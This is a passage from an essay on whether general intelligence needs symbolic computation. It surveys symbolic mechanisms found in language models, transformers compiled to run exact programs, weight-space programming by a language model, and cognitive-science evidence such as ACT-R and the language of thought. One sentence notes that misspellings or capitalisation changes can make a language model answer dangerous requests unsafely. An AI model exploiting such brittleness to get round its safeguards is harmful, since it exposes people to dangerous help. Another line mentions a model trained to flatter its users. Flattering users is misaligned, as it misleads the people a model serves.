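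In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle. They shifted a network's internal vector for the third word from one rule to the other and counted how often the answer switched to match. The table gives the results from when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

| Words in the training data | Rules | Answers that switched |
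|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

The networks trained on 100 words and two rules solved new puzzles correctly, but their answers rarely switched, so correct answers alone are poor evidence of a symbolic mechanism. With much longer training, these networks also developed such a mechanism. The architecture made little difference to the final result. Even a plain network without attention reached 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps.

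The small transformers only partly reproduced the mechanism in Llama3-70B. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds, and applied the rule by rotating their internal vectors instead. The test is also fairly easy to pass with only two rules, because a network would just need a simple internal switch between "copy the first word" and "copy the second", and one could describe such a switch without mentioning variables. The result with ten rules is harder to explain this way.

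### Why networks develop this structure

One explanation is that intelligence needs symbols, so any network that becomes capable enough will develop them. Yang and colleagues say their results can be seen as vindicating the claim that human cognitive abilities depend on some form of symbol processing, innate or learned. McCoy and colleagues argue that symbolic structure must be important for intelligent behaviour if networks develop it without being designed to.

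The choice of tasks limits how much these experiments support this explanation. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could solve all of their tasks perfectly. Any system that makes a sentence passive has to track which noun is the subject, so it is not surprising that GPT-OSS does. The letter-sorting networks, whose task did not depend on order, showed no sign of representing order. A network may therefore develop symbolic structure for grammar and code but not for recognising a face or balancing a robot, and general intelligence includes both kinds of ability.

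Griffiths and colleagues prefer to treat symbols as a description of the problem a system solves, which is Marr's computational level. They suspect that the algorithm underneath only approximates a symbolic one. They point out that networks can now combine ideas and produce new sentences, abilities that psychologists once took as signs of symbols in the human mind. Yet a misspelling or a change of capital letters can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which would be odd for a system that followed explicit rules.

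The editing experiments are hard to reconcile with the view that symbols are only a description. If GPT-OSS did not represent the word "polite" and its role separately, subtracting one calculated vector and adding another should not move the adjective in its answer. Griffiths and colleagues allowed for such a finding, and two of them, McCoy and Webb, later produced some of the evidence. The group's idea of approximation still fits the failed edits and the variables that carried traces of particular words.

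Nobody knows how much of a large model works this way. The detailed evidence covers six tasks in GPT-OSS and one kind of puzzle in Llama3-70B. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and his team has shifted its focus to safety work that can produce results sooner.

The structure might also come from the training data. People use grammar, logic and programming languages to produce much of the text that language models learn from. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks show these human-like abilities only after training on data generated by symbolic systems. Lake and Baroni's network learned from explicit grammars, and Li and Webb's networks learned from sequences that a program generated by rule. Networks trained on first-person video, or on as much language as a child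 hears, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. But those networks had far less data than large language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symbols. A better test would be to train a very large network on video and movement, with no speech or writing, and then look for fillers and roles in its vectors.

If the symbolic structure in trained networks comes from their data, networks may need symbolic systems to learn, but not as separate components when they run. That would support a weaker claim than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, because the necessary symbols could be in human-written text rather than in the machine's design.

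## Exact computers built into network weights

A network can learn symbolic structure in training, or a compiler can build it into the weights. Compilers normally translate a program into instructions for a processor, but this kind translates it into the weights of a transformer. It calculates every weight from the program, so the network needs no training data, and anyone who knows the program knows what the network should do.

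### From one program to a whole computer

In a transformer layer, attention copies information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. RASP, a programming language from 2021, has operations that correspond to both parts. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into weights, as Shaw, Cohan and colleagues explain in *ALTA* (2025). For example, a RASP program can reverse a word by having each position read the letter equally far from the other end, and Tracr sets the attention weights accordingly.

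A network compiled in this way can run only the program built into it. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) described a more flexible design, where the weights form a simple computer and the program is part of the input. The network's output becomes its next input, so each pass continues where the last one stopped. That computer needed ten layers to support a single type of instruction. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) supports 22 types with eight layers.

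### One instruction from fetch to write

Loom keeps everything in one large table of numbers. The default version has 1,024 columns: 32 for scratch work, 64 for data and 928 for instructions. Each column has a binary address, written with +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0.

Suppose cell 40 contains 3, cell 41 contains 5, and the instruction in column 100 is "40, 41, 120". This instruction subtracts the value in cell 40 from the value in cell 41, then jumps to column 120 if the result is zero or negative. The program counter, which records where the next instruction is, contains 100, so the network carries out this whole instruction in one forward pass.

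| Layer | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention fetches the instruction | 40, 41, 120 |
| 2 | Attention reads the data | 3 and 5 |
| 3 | Attention follows any pointers; the feed-forward part rounds the data | No pointers here |
| 4 | The feed-forward part subtracts | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 5 | Attention writes the result | Cell 41 now contains 2 |
| 6 | The feed-forward part tests the result and adds 1 to the program counter | 2 is positive; 101 |
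| 7 | The feed-forward part chooses the next instruction | 101 |
| 8 | The feed-forward part rounds memory and program counter to exactly ±1 | – |

To fetch the instruction, attention compares the program counter with each column's address by multiplying the corresponding entries and adding up the products. Two identical ten-bit addresses score 10, and two that differ in one bit score 8. Attention converts scores into weights with an exponential function. With Loom's settings, a score two points higher gets about 500 million times the weight, so the wrong instructions contribute almost nothing. The column that holds the program counter matches itself just as well as the right instruction does, so the values arrive at about half strength, and the feed-forward part restores them to full strength.

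Subtraction uses a different trick. For each bit of the answer, let P be its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on), and let D be the difference between the two numbers once all higher bits have been dropped. The bit is then

$$r = [D \ge -P] + [D \le -1] + [D \ge P] - 1$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. A feed-forward part can compute each bracket with two units, since for any whole number t

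$$[t \ge 0] = \max(0,\, t+1) - \max(0,\, t)$$

For 5 − 3, or 101 − 011 in binary, the calculation is as follows.

| Bit | D | P | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Twos | 1 − 3 = −2 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| Fours | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 | 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

The answer is 010, or 2. The layer computes all the bits at once without passing a borrow from one column to the next, a kind of step that is hard for trained networks. Turkcan checked the method on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. For the other 21 types of instruction, the second layer prepares two inputs whose difference is the required result.

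Loom can run programs written in a subset of C, including a 284-instruction Sudoku solver and a playable game of Snake. It is not a language model, though, and contains no information about words.

### Percepta's interpreter

Percepta, an AI company, attracted more attention with a compiled transformer that writes tokens as a language model does. Percepta announced it on its blog, *Field Notes* (2026), on 11 March. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C programs can be translated into. The network has seven layers, which contain only about 64,000 weights, judging by the code in the post.

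To add 3 and 5, the network receives four instructions: store 3, store 5, add, and output. It writes 3, then 5, then 8, and after each number records how the stack of stored values has grown or shrunk. Entries in this trace don't change once written, so the network works out the current state by looking back at earlier entries, much as in the proof that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine.

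Looking back gets slower as the trace grows, because ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one. Tzamos avoids this by giving each attention head only two numbers per token. A value stored at address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a search for address i uses the query (i, 1). Their score is

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

which is highest when j equals i. Keys with two numbers are points on a plane, and the best match for a query is always on the outer boundary of the points. The software can keep that boundary in order and find the match by repeatedly halving the search. With a million tokens in the trace, this takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million. The method requires attention to pick only the best match, and the language models now in use have larger heads and spread their attention, so they cannot simply adopt it.

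The network generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and uses at most five per instruction, so it runs at least 6,000 instructions per second. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. The same processor could run the solver directly at billions of instructions per second. Tzamos reports 100% accuracy on hard Sudokus and concludes that generating one token at a time is no obstacle to solving them. That is right, but people wrote the solver, so we can't infer from the result whether a network could discover one.

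Loom overwrites its table, so every instruction takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running, but a program that needs more columns than the table has won't fit. Percepta's network instead keeps a trace of every intermediate step. The trace has no such fixed limit and can be inspected at any step, but it takes up more memory as the program runs.

### A processor inside Qwen

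*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, October 2026) adds a compiled computer to a working language model by placing 11 compiled layers in front of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The new layers form a 32-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an instruction set found in many real chips. The processor passes the official RISC-V tests and has run 18 million instructions without an error.

Its memory exploits a feature of Qwen's design. Three in four of Qwen's attention layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a table S of fixed size and updates it at every token:

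$$S_t = \alpha S_{t-1} + \beta\, k_t \left(v_t - \alpha S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}$$

The key k determines which rows to change, and v is the new value. The gate α controls how much of the old table is kept, and β controls how strongly the new value replaces the old one. In the trained model, stored values fade and blend. With a gate of 0.99, 37% of a value would be left after 100 tokens.

Agrawal's compiler sets α and β to 1 in the new layers and uses keys with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Suppose row 2 contains (0, 1, 1) and the processor writes (1, 0, 1) to it. The update adds the difference between the new and old values, (1, −1, 0), so row 2 becomes exactly (1, 0, 1) and all other rows stay unchanged. A query with a single 1 then reads the row back without error, as an address does in ordinary computer memory.

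Qwen needed no extra training to use the processor. It writes a request in the format it already uses for tool calls, and the compiled layers run the calculation and write the reply. An instruction that changes memory takes three tokens, one to name the row, one for the value and one to finish. PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer* (2026), a Korean summary of the project's documents, reports an average of 1.0 to 1.55 tokens per instruction for C programs. The average is lower presumably because most instructions don't write to memory.

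The arithmetic happens inside the network, but the system depends on outside software. A driver called RvChat loads the processor's basic program into the DeltaNet tables and keeps the processor's tokens out of Qwen's own layers.

Agrawal compared the model with the original Qwen, alone and with a Python tool, on sets of 40 arithmetic problems each.

| Problems | Qwen alone | Qwenputer | Qwen with Python |
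|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large numbers | 55% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Dividing large numbers | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Longer chains of multiplication and division | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |

Qwenputer and the Python tool differ by one problem in each row, so the test doesn't show that either is more accurate. Both are clearly better than Qwen alone. Since the processor calculates exactly, the remaining mistakes probably come from Qwen sending it the wrong problem or misreporting the answer, which can happen with any solver.

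However, the processor adds many parameters. The model's download page, *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, lists 9 billion, more than twice as many as the original model has. Agrawal says that the processor runs C programs "a bit slowly". *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes a related system, QwenPU, that uses an embedded processor to run a tiny language model that writes stories. Each character of a story takes the larger model about 25,000 tokens.

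Chawla and Dhiman removed that overhead by compiling a story-writing network directly into the layers of a larger model, at one token per character. Qwen's number format represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but only some larger ones, so they trained a network whose neurons are either on or off and kept every sum within that range. This network predicted text less well than the one QwenPU runs, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 (lower is better).

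### Learning to be an interpreter

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, come close to showing that training can build an exact computer into a network's weights. They designed MicroPy, a small programming language that can express any computation, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to execute it. Every step in a MicroPy program either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or replaces an expression with a simpler one. For example, "if A then B else C" becomes B when A is true. There are only a few such rules, so a network that has learned them all can in principle run any program.

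The training programs were random and meaningless, and their runs were at most 128 lines long. People wrote the test programs to do useful things, such as binary multiplication and solving logical formulas, in runs of up to 7,552 lines. The network predicted every token correctly, on runs up to 60 times longer than any in training.

Ordinary software helped the network by applying each predicted step and deleting intermediate work that the program no longer needed, so the network never had to read more than 4,096 tokens at once. The researchers also generated training examples to cover situations that random programs seldom reach. Even so, the network learned its weights through gradient training, and its success counts against the claim that such training cannot find an exact procedure.

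Training the network was less direct than compiling one. The network processed nearly 500 billion tokens of examples to learn a language whose rules fit on a page. It has about 900 times as many weights as Percepta's layers, though the two handle different languages. Its correctness is also less certain because the evidence comes from tests, whereas a compiler's designer can prove that a compiled network is correct.

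### Weights written by a language model

A language model can also choose weights by reasoning about what they should do. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) named this method in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* and tried it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in eight experiments.

In one experiment, Astra wrote networks from scratch to play three simple video games, without any practice games. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) lists their average scores over 1,000 games alongside those of networks trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

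| Game | Written by Astra | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Maier points out that Astra first designed a program and then converted it into weights. For Breakout, the program works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Astra therefore acted as a compiler, so a fair comparison would include the same program as ordinary code, which would presumably play just as well. Astra's Go network also followed hand-designed rules about groups of stones and their free neighbouring points. It won only 26 to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size, but 70 to 79% after Astra was allowed 50 test runs to improve it.

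*Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) reports the same pattern. Toumbourou had Claude Fable 5.2 write a 5,994-weight classifier for handwritten digits, and recognised in it the hand-crafted methods that deep learning replaced.

Astra also read the weights of four trained networks, without tools, and named the right game for each. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replies that the inputs had labels such as "agent", and that three lines of Python produce a map from which a person could guess most of the games. Astra failed in all four attempts at a harder task, using only the weights to pick out a model trained to flatter its users.

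The language model Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck repeating itself. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, 93% of its answers hit the length limit. In one experiment, Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights and raised its accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the repair. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one productive and one repetitive, ran them through the model and averaged the difference between its internal vectors. This gave a direction u in which the vectors move when the model is looping. Astra then changed selected columns w of the weights in two layers:

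$$w \to w - \alpha\,(u^{\top} w)\,u$$

With α = 1, a column no longer pushes the model towards looping. Astra used α = 6, so a column pushed the other way, five times as strongly as before. Changes along a random direction had little effect.

Astra spent about eight hours deciding which columns to change and by how much. Barry realised that this was a standard optimisation problem of finding the smallest change that counteracts looping without affecting productive text. An off-the-shelf solver took over 20 minutes per run, but one Barry wrote for graphics processors took about a minute. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's.

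| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Solver, with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Solver, with a direction found by a simple repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% |

Barry found the direction in the last row without a language model, although he reused the two layers Astra had chosen and knew from Astra's work what kind of edit to look for. The repair added no mathematical ability. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra raised accuracy only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Honnibal (2026) stresses in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra wrote Python programs for this experiment and ran the model to see what happened, rather than contemplating raw numbers.

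Weight-space programming is closer to ordinary programming than it sounds. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim, 2026), a language model wrote a program that fills 97% of another model's stored weights with statistics about text. Gradient descent still had to train the remaining 103 million weights, but the prefilled weights reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 11%.

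### One paradigm or two

In Tzamos's view, language models that use tools still cannot compute, just as people who build aeroplanes still cannot fly. He wants the computation to happen inside the network. Whether that makes Qwenputer a single paradigm depends on what one compares.

| Test | Qwenputer | Trained MicroPy interpreter | Qwen with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Network layers throughout | Network layers, plus software that applies each step | Network layers and an interpreter |
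| Representation | Learned vectors in Qwen, exact bits in the processor | Learned vectors that produce symbolic steps | Learned vectors in Qwen, exact values in Python |
| Origin | Training and a compiler | Training | Training and human programmers |
| Removable parts | Yes | No obvious dividing line | Yes |

The hardware a system runs on is the weakest test of whether it uses more than one kind of computation, because different kinds can share hardware. Qwenputer uses only layer types that Qwen already had and runs on one graphics card, but Qwen and a Python interpreter can also run on one computer.

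The origin of a network's weights matters more for what we can know about the network than for what it does. If training happened to produce the same weights that Agrawal's compiler calculated, the processor would work the same way, but nobody would have a proof that it did. Training chose the weights of the story writer in *LM²*, and a compiler then translated them. The story writer carries out its computation exactly, but the result is a statistical guess about the next letter.

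Removing the 11 compiled layers gives a clearer answer, because what remains is the original Qwen, with the same weights and the same 55% score on large multiplications. In *LM²*, each part can work without the other. The compiled part contributes nothing while the larger model writes ordinary text, and during a story the software can skip the larger model's layers without changing any of the text. Two parts that run independently and represent information differently are two paradigms, even if they are stored in the same file.

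Qwenputer is therefore a hybrid system. It shows that exact computation can run inside a network, but it leaves open whether a general intelligence needs exact computation as a second, separate kind. The trained interpreter is better evidence that one kind of computation is enough, because a single set of learned weights does both the lookup and the rewriting.

Qwen also hasn't learned to "fly" in Tzamos's sense, because it sends its processor a request and reads the reply. It uses the same format as a call to Python and gets almost the same accuracy.

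## Evidence from human minds

The trained MicroPy interpreter is a single network, but it can only run programs. The human brain is a far more general example, because it learns languages, proves theorems and catches balls, all with neurons.

### The existence argument

People's general intelligence comes from their brains, which are networks of neurons, so a network of neurons can be generally intelligent. One working example is enough to establish this, even if nobody understands how it works. The argument fits connectionism, the programme of explaining thought through neural networks. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) quotes the best-known statement of connectionism, from 1986, that intelligence emerges from "the interactions of large numbers of simple processing units".

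The argument applies to AI only if artificial networks can do what biological ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes artificial networks as simplified models of the brain, with units in place of neurons and weights in place of the effects of synapses. The simplification is large. In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. An artificial brain might therefore need many more units than a brain has neurons, but since the imitation worked, this difference gives no reason to think that artificial units can't do the same computation.

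The difference between how brains and language models learn is harder to dismiss. Children start with brains whose wiring evolution has already shaped, and they learn from far fewer words than language models do. The existence of brains therefore doesn't show that gradient descent, or any other known training method, will find weights that make an artificial network equally capable.

Neurons might support more than one kind of computation, as chips do. If some brain circuits compared patterns while others applied rules to discrete symbols, the brain would be a hybrid in its representations and algorithms, even though its hardware is entirely neural. To find out whether it is one, we have to look at how the brain divides its work.

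### Fast and slow learning

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. Zola-Morgan and Squire tested this in monkeys in 1990. The monkeys learned 100 pairs of objects in batches, from 16 weeks to 2 weeks before surgeons removed the hippocampal formation. Afterwards, they remembered the oldest pairs as well as healthy monkeys did, but the recent pairs much less well. Healthy monkeys remembered the recent pairs best, as is usual.

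In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly explained such results with two learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, then reinstates the memory many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each repetition slightly changes the connections there. Old memories survive hippocampal damage because they are already stored in the neocortex.

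A simulation by McClelland and colleagues showed why one learning system might not be enough. They took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, then taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim but don't fly. When they trained it only on the penguin facts, it learned them quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned them more slowly but lost little. Slow, mixed training protects general knowledge, but an animal also has to remember things that happened only once.

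The two systems also represent memories differently. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that far fewer neurons fire at a time in areas of the hippocampus than in the neocortex, which reduces the overlap between memories. If each memory activated a random 25% of the neurons, two memories would share about 25% of their active neurons, compared with about 1% if each activated a random 1%.

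This is good evidence that a brain benefits from more than one learning system, but neither system needs symbols, since O'Reilly and Norman model both as neural networks. In R&D World, Dharshan Kumaran of DeepMind says that the idea of two learning systems also inspired part of the networks that learned to play Space Invaders and Breakout. They stored recent moments of play in a memory buffer, which was an ordinary list in computer memory, and replayed them in mixed order. This exact storage served the role of the hippocampus during training, but the finished network could play without it.

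### Intuition and deliberation

Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents. A little algebra gives the correct answer, 5 cents. On the surface, System 1 resembles a neural network and System 2 resembles a symbolic program.

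Experiments fit this comparison poorly. Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure while remembering something else, and then let them think again. Many of those who ended up with the right answer had already given it the first time, so deliberation had not corrected their intuition.

Fast judgements can also depend on a single statement. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) discusses a 2017 study by Kurdi and Banaji of implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Some participants saw a group paired 37 times with pleasant or unpleasant things. Others were only told that they would see such pairings. The statement changed attitudes much more than the pairings did, and adding the pairings to the statement had no detectable further effect.

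Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that even fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) uses structured, sentence-like representations. Their work counts against the theory that intuition consists only of associations built up by repetition. It is weaker evidence against neural networks in general, since a language model can also change its answer after reading one sentence. Fast and slow thinking may differ in time and effort without being different kinds of computation.

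### Language and logic in the brain

Brain imaging and studies of brain damage have found a clearer division. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested whether logical reasoning uses the brain's language areas. They scanned healthy adults, 29 in all according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, during three kinds of task:

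- **Induction:** People worked out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. In the control task, they applied a rule they already knew.
- **Deduction:** People judged harder and easier arguments. From "if the block is large, it is not yellow" and "the block is large", it is easy to infer that the block is not yellow. It is harder to infer from "the block is yellow" that it is not large.
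- **Matrix reasoning:** People looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns. In the control task, it was obvious at a glance.

If people reason in language, the brain's language areas should be more active when the reasoning is harder. Their activity did not increase significantly for harder deduction or matrix reasoning. It increased slightly for harder induction, by less than a quarter of the difference in activity between reading sentences and reading nonsense words. Harder reasoning activated other areas instead, which differed between induction and deduction.

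The researchers also tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Both had great difficulty working out who splashed whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one found 19 of 25 number rules and the other found 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people did. Both scored well above average for their age on matrix reasoning. They could not attempt the verbal arguments, so the evidence from brain damage is weaker for pure deduction.

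Mathematics is similarly separate from language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of people with severe aphasia who can still solve mathematical problems, and brain scans in which the language areas hardly respond to mathematics. It also describes deaf children who grew up with little access to language but still learned mathematics and reasoned about causes, though some kinds of reasoning developed late.

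Some evidence suggests that reasoning does depend on language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tasks. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring brain areas together, which would explain the correlation. It is hard to explain how their two patients could reason so well if reasoning depended on language. But both patients lost language as adults, so language might still have helped them learn to reason.

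These findings separate language from logic, but they don't separate neural from symbolic computation. A scan shows where the brain is active but not how it represents a problem. Kean and colleagues list several ways the brain might handle logic, including spatial models of a situation, remembered templates and abstract symbols. Fedorenko and colleagues also leave open whether thought is symbolic, non-symbolic or a combination of the two.

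### The language of thought

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that much of human thought is symbolic. The language-of-thought hypothesis they defend holds that many mental representations are like sentences in a formal language, which need not resemble English. They describe six properties of such representations.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Discrete parts | "Square" can be removed from "pink square object" without affecting "pink". In a picture, the same patch shows both. |
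| Roles independent of fillers | "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". |
| Predicates and arguments | Applying "tall" to "Mary" gives a statement that is true or false. |
| Logical operators | NOT, AND, OR, IF |
| Use in many inferences | The mind moves automatically from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". |
| Abstract content | A symbol for "bottle" specifies no shape or colour. |

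A representation need not have all six, but the hypothesis predicts that they tend to occur together. Finding some of them should therefore make the others more likely.

People who have to remember several objects sometimes attach the colour of one to another, which suggests that the mind stores colour and object as separate parts. Other evidence comes from an experiment in which people learned invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with a full set of logical operators matched human learning better than models based on similarity to earlier examples.

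Connectionists have several replies. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton argued in 2015 that the success of neural networks at translation made it doubtful that understanding a sentence requires internal symbols and inference rules. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) also denies that inference needs a language-like code in the brain. It treats an inference as a change from one representation to another that can be judged rational or irrational. Another reply is that symbolic models are useful summaries of processes that only roughly fit them.

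Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that minds also use images and associations, and that a network might match people by implementing a language of thought. But they argue that in networks built on tensor products, Smolensky's way of binding words to roles, the words and roles aren't truly independent because the original parts don't survive in the result. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS weaken this objection, because words and roles functioned as separable in the network even though they weren't visible as separate pieces.

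In *Neither neural networks nor the language-of-thought alone make a complete game*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2023) accept language-like representations but say that we can't understand them apart from the rest of the mind. The strongest evidence for a language of thought therefore bears on what a mind represents, not on whether it needs a separate symbolic component.

### Rules and activation in ACT-R

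ACT-R, a theory of the mind that researchers can run as a program, specifies how symbols and graded quantities might work together. John Anderson and his colleagues developed it. Its knowledge of how to do things consists of if–then rules, and its knowledge of facts consists of small structures called chunks. When a child adds 3 and 4, a rule might request a fact about 3 + 4, and another rule might write down the answer. Whether the child remembers the fact, and how fast, depends on a number called its activation. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the equation for a chunk i as

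$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}, \qquad B_i = \ln\sum_k t_k^{-d}$$

B reflects how often and how recently the person has used the chunk. Each $t_k$ is the time since one use, and d, usually 0.5, sets how fast memories fade. A fact used 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago has a B of ln(1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10), or −0.22. A fact used only once, 100 seconds ago, has a B of −2.30 and is harder to retrieve.

The other term adds activation from whatever the person is thinking about. Each item j in the current goal gets an equal share $W_j$ of attention, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of its link to the chunk:

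$$S_{ji} \approx \ln\frac{P(i \mid j)}{P(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the person will need the chunk when j is present, divided by the probability that they will need it in general. If someone knows three equally useful facts about a lawyer instead of one, P(i | j) falls from 1 to 1/3, and S falls by ln 3, or 1.10. If the lawyer gets half the attention, activation (A) falls by 0.55. Retrieval time in ACT-R is proportional to $e^{-A}$, so it rises by about 73%.

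The theory therefore predicts that people will recognise a fact more slowly if they know other facts about the same things. Anderson had tested this in 1974. People memorised sentences such as "A hippie is in the park". Each person and place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. People took about 1.1 seconds to recognise a sentence whose person and place appeared nowhere else, and about 1.4 seconds when both appeared in three. Anderson (1983) explained this "fan effect" by saying that a concept's activation spreads more thinly when more paths lead from it.

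ACT-R fits the effect well, but Anderson knew about the effect before he built ACT-R, so this is a weaker test than a successful new prediction. *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, by Fisher, Fegley and colleagues, reports that the theory accounts well for one to four associations, but that little is known about what it predicts at realistic scales. Under the simple assumptions above, knowing 1,000 facts about a friend would make each one about 30 times slower to retrieve. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) also criticizes the theory because parts of it, including the decay rate, vary between publications without explanation.

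ACT-R shows that rules and graded activation together can explain human behaviour. However, its activation comes from a hand-written equation rather than a trained network. A network that learned to produce the same reaction times might contain no separate store of rules.

### Drawing conclusions about minds from networks

A network that behaves like a person need not work like one. For example, a person doing long multiplication and a computer processor get the same answer to 4,327 × 5,816 by different procedures. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe inferring a shared mechanism from shared behaviour as a logical fallacy. A network that works as the brain does should behave as people do, but the converse doesn't follow.

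Guest and Martin (2025) connect this caution to a change in connectionism. Earlier researchers typically built networks to explore what a theory of the mind would imply, and accepted that a good fit did not prove the theory. Since about 2010, some researchers have treated accurate prediction as the goal, or even as a form of understanding. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) defend the use of networks as brain models. They argue for judging the programme by whether it keeps producing new insights, not by the successes and failures of current networks.

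The same caution applies to symbolic models. A logical model that predicts how people learn "wudsy" may still use a different procedure from theirs. For AI, this means that people could think in symbols even if a language model can be intelligent without them, so evidence about one doesn't establish how the other must work.

### Paper, notation and calculators

Most people cannot reliably multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. They can do it on paper because the paper stores the digits and the carries, so they can work one small step at a time. Kean and colleagues suggest that words, digits and diagrams similarly help thinking by letting people offload intermediate results. One of their patients with aphasia drew diagrams to explain the number rules he had found.

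A few people can learn to do long arithmetic in their heads. In 1980, Shakuntala Devi multiplied two 13-digit numbers this way in 28 seconds. But for nearly everyone, it is easier and more reliable to use something outside the brain.

Someone who works through a problem on paper still carries out every operation, much as a language model does when it writes out a chain of thought. A calculator carries out the operations for its user, like the interpreter that executes a model's tool call. A person with a calculator is therefore a hybrid system in a way that a person with a pencil is not, although the second person may be following symbolic rules.

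Supporters of hybrids can point out that science and engineering depend on aids such as writing and calculators. Almost no one can reliably multiply fifteen-digit numbers unaided, so the brain doesn't show that a neural system alone can do it. But people were generally intelligent long before they invented writing, let alone calculators. This supports the view that one general system can acquire other kinds of computation as tools, without having them built in.

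The comparison with AI is imperfect, because many people developed modern notation and calculators over thousands of years, and most of us only learn to use them. Language models likewise received their interpreters and solvers from people. If using a calculator well is enough for general intelligence, the calculator can stay outside the system. Requiring reliable calculation without help would mean that most people lack general intelligence.

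## What a symbolic component can guarantee

People trust calculators partly because the circuits follow fixed rules that engineers can check. Some researchers similarly argue that people would have better reason to trust a hybrid AI system than a network of equal ability. Mättas and colleagues describe the aim of neuro-symbolic AI as systems that are interpretable, reliable and accountable as well as effective. In *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025) accept that a symbolic program or a network could in principle do their task alone, but they prefer a hybrid for practical reasons, including that a network provides no precise description to verify.

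The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can inspect explicit rules.
2. If the rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, then whatever follows from true premises is true.
3. Therefore a system with a symbolic part can come with a guarantee that a network alone cannot offer.

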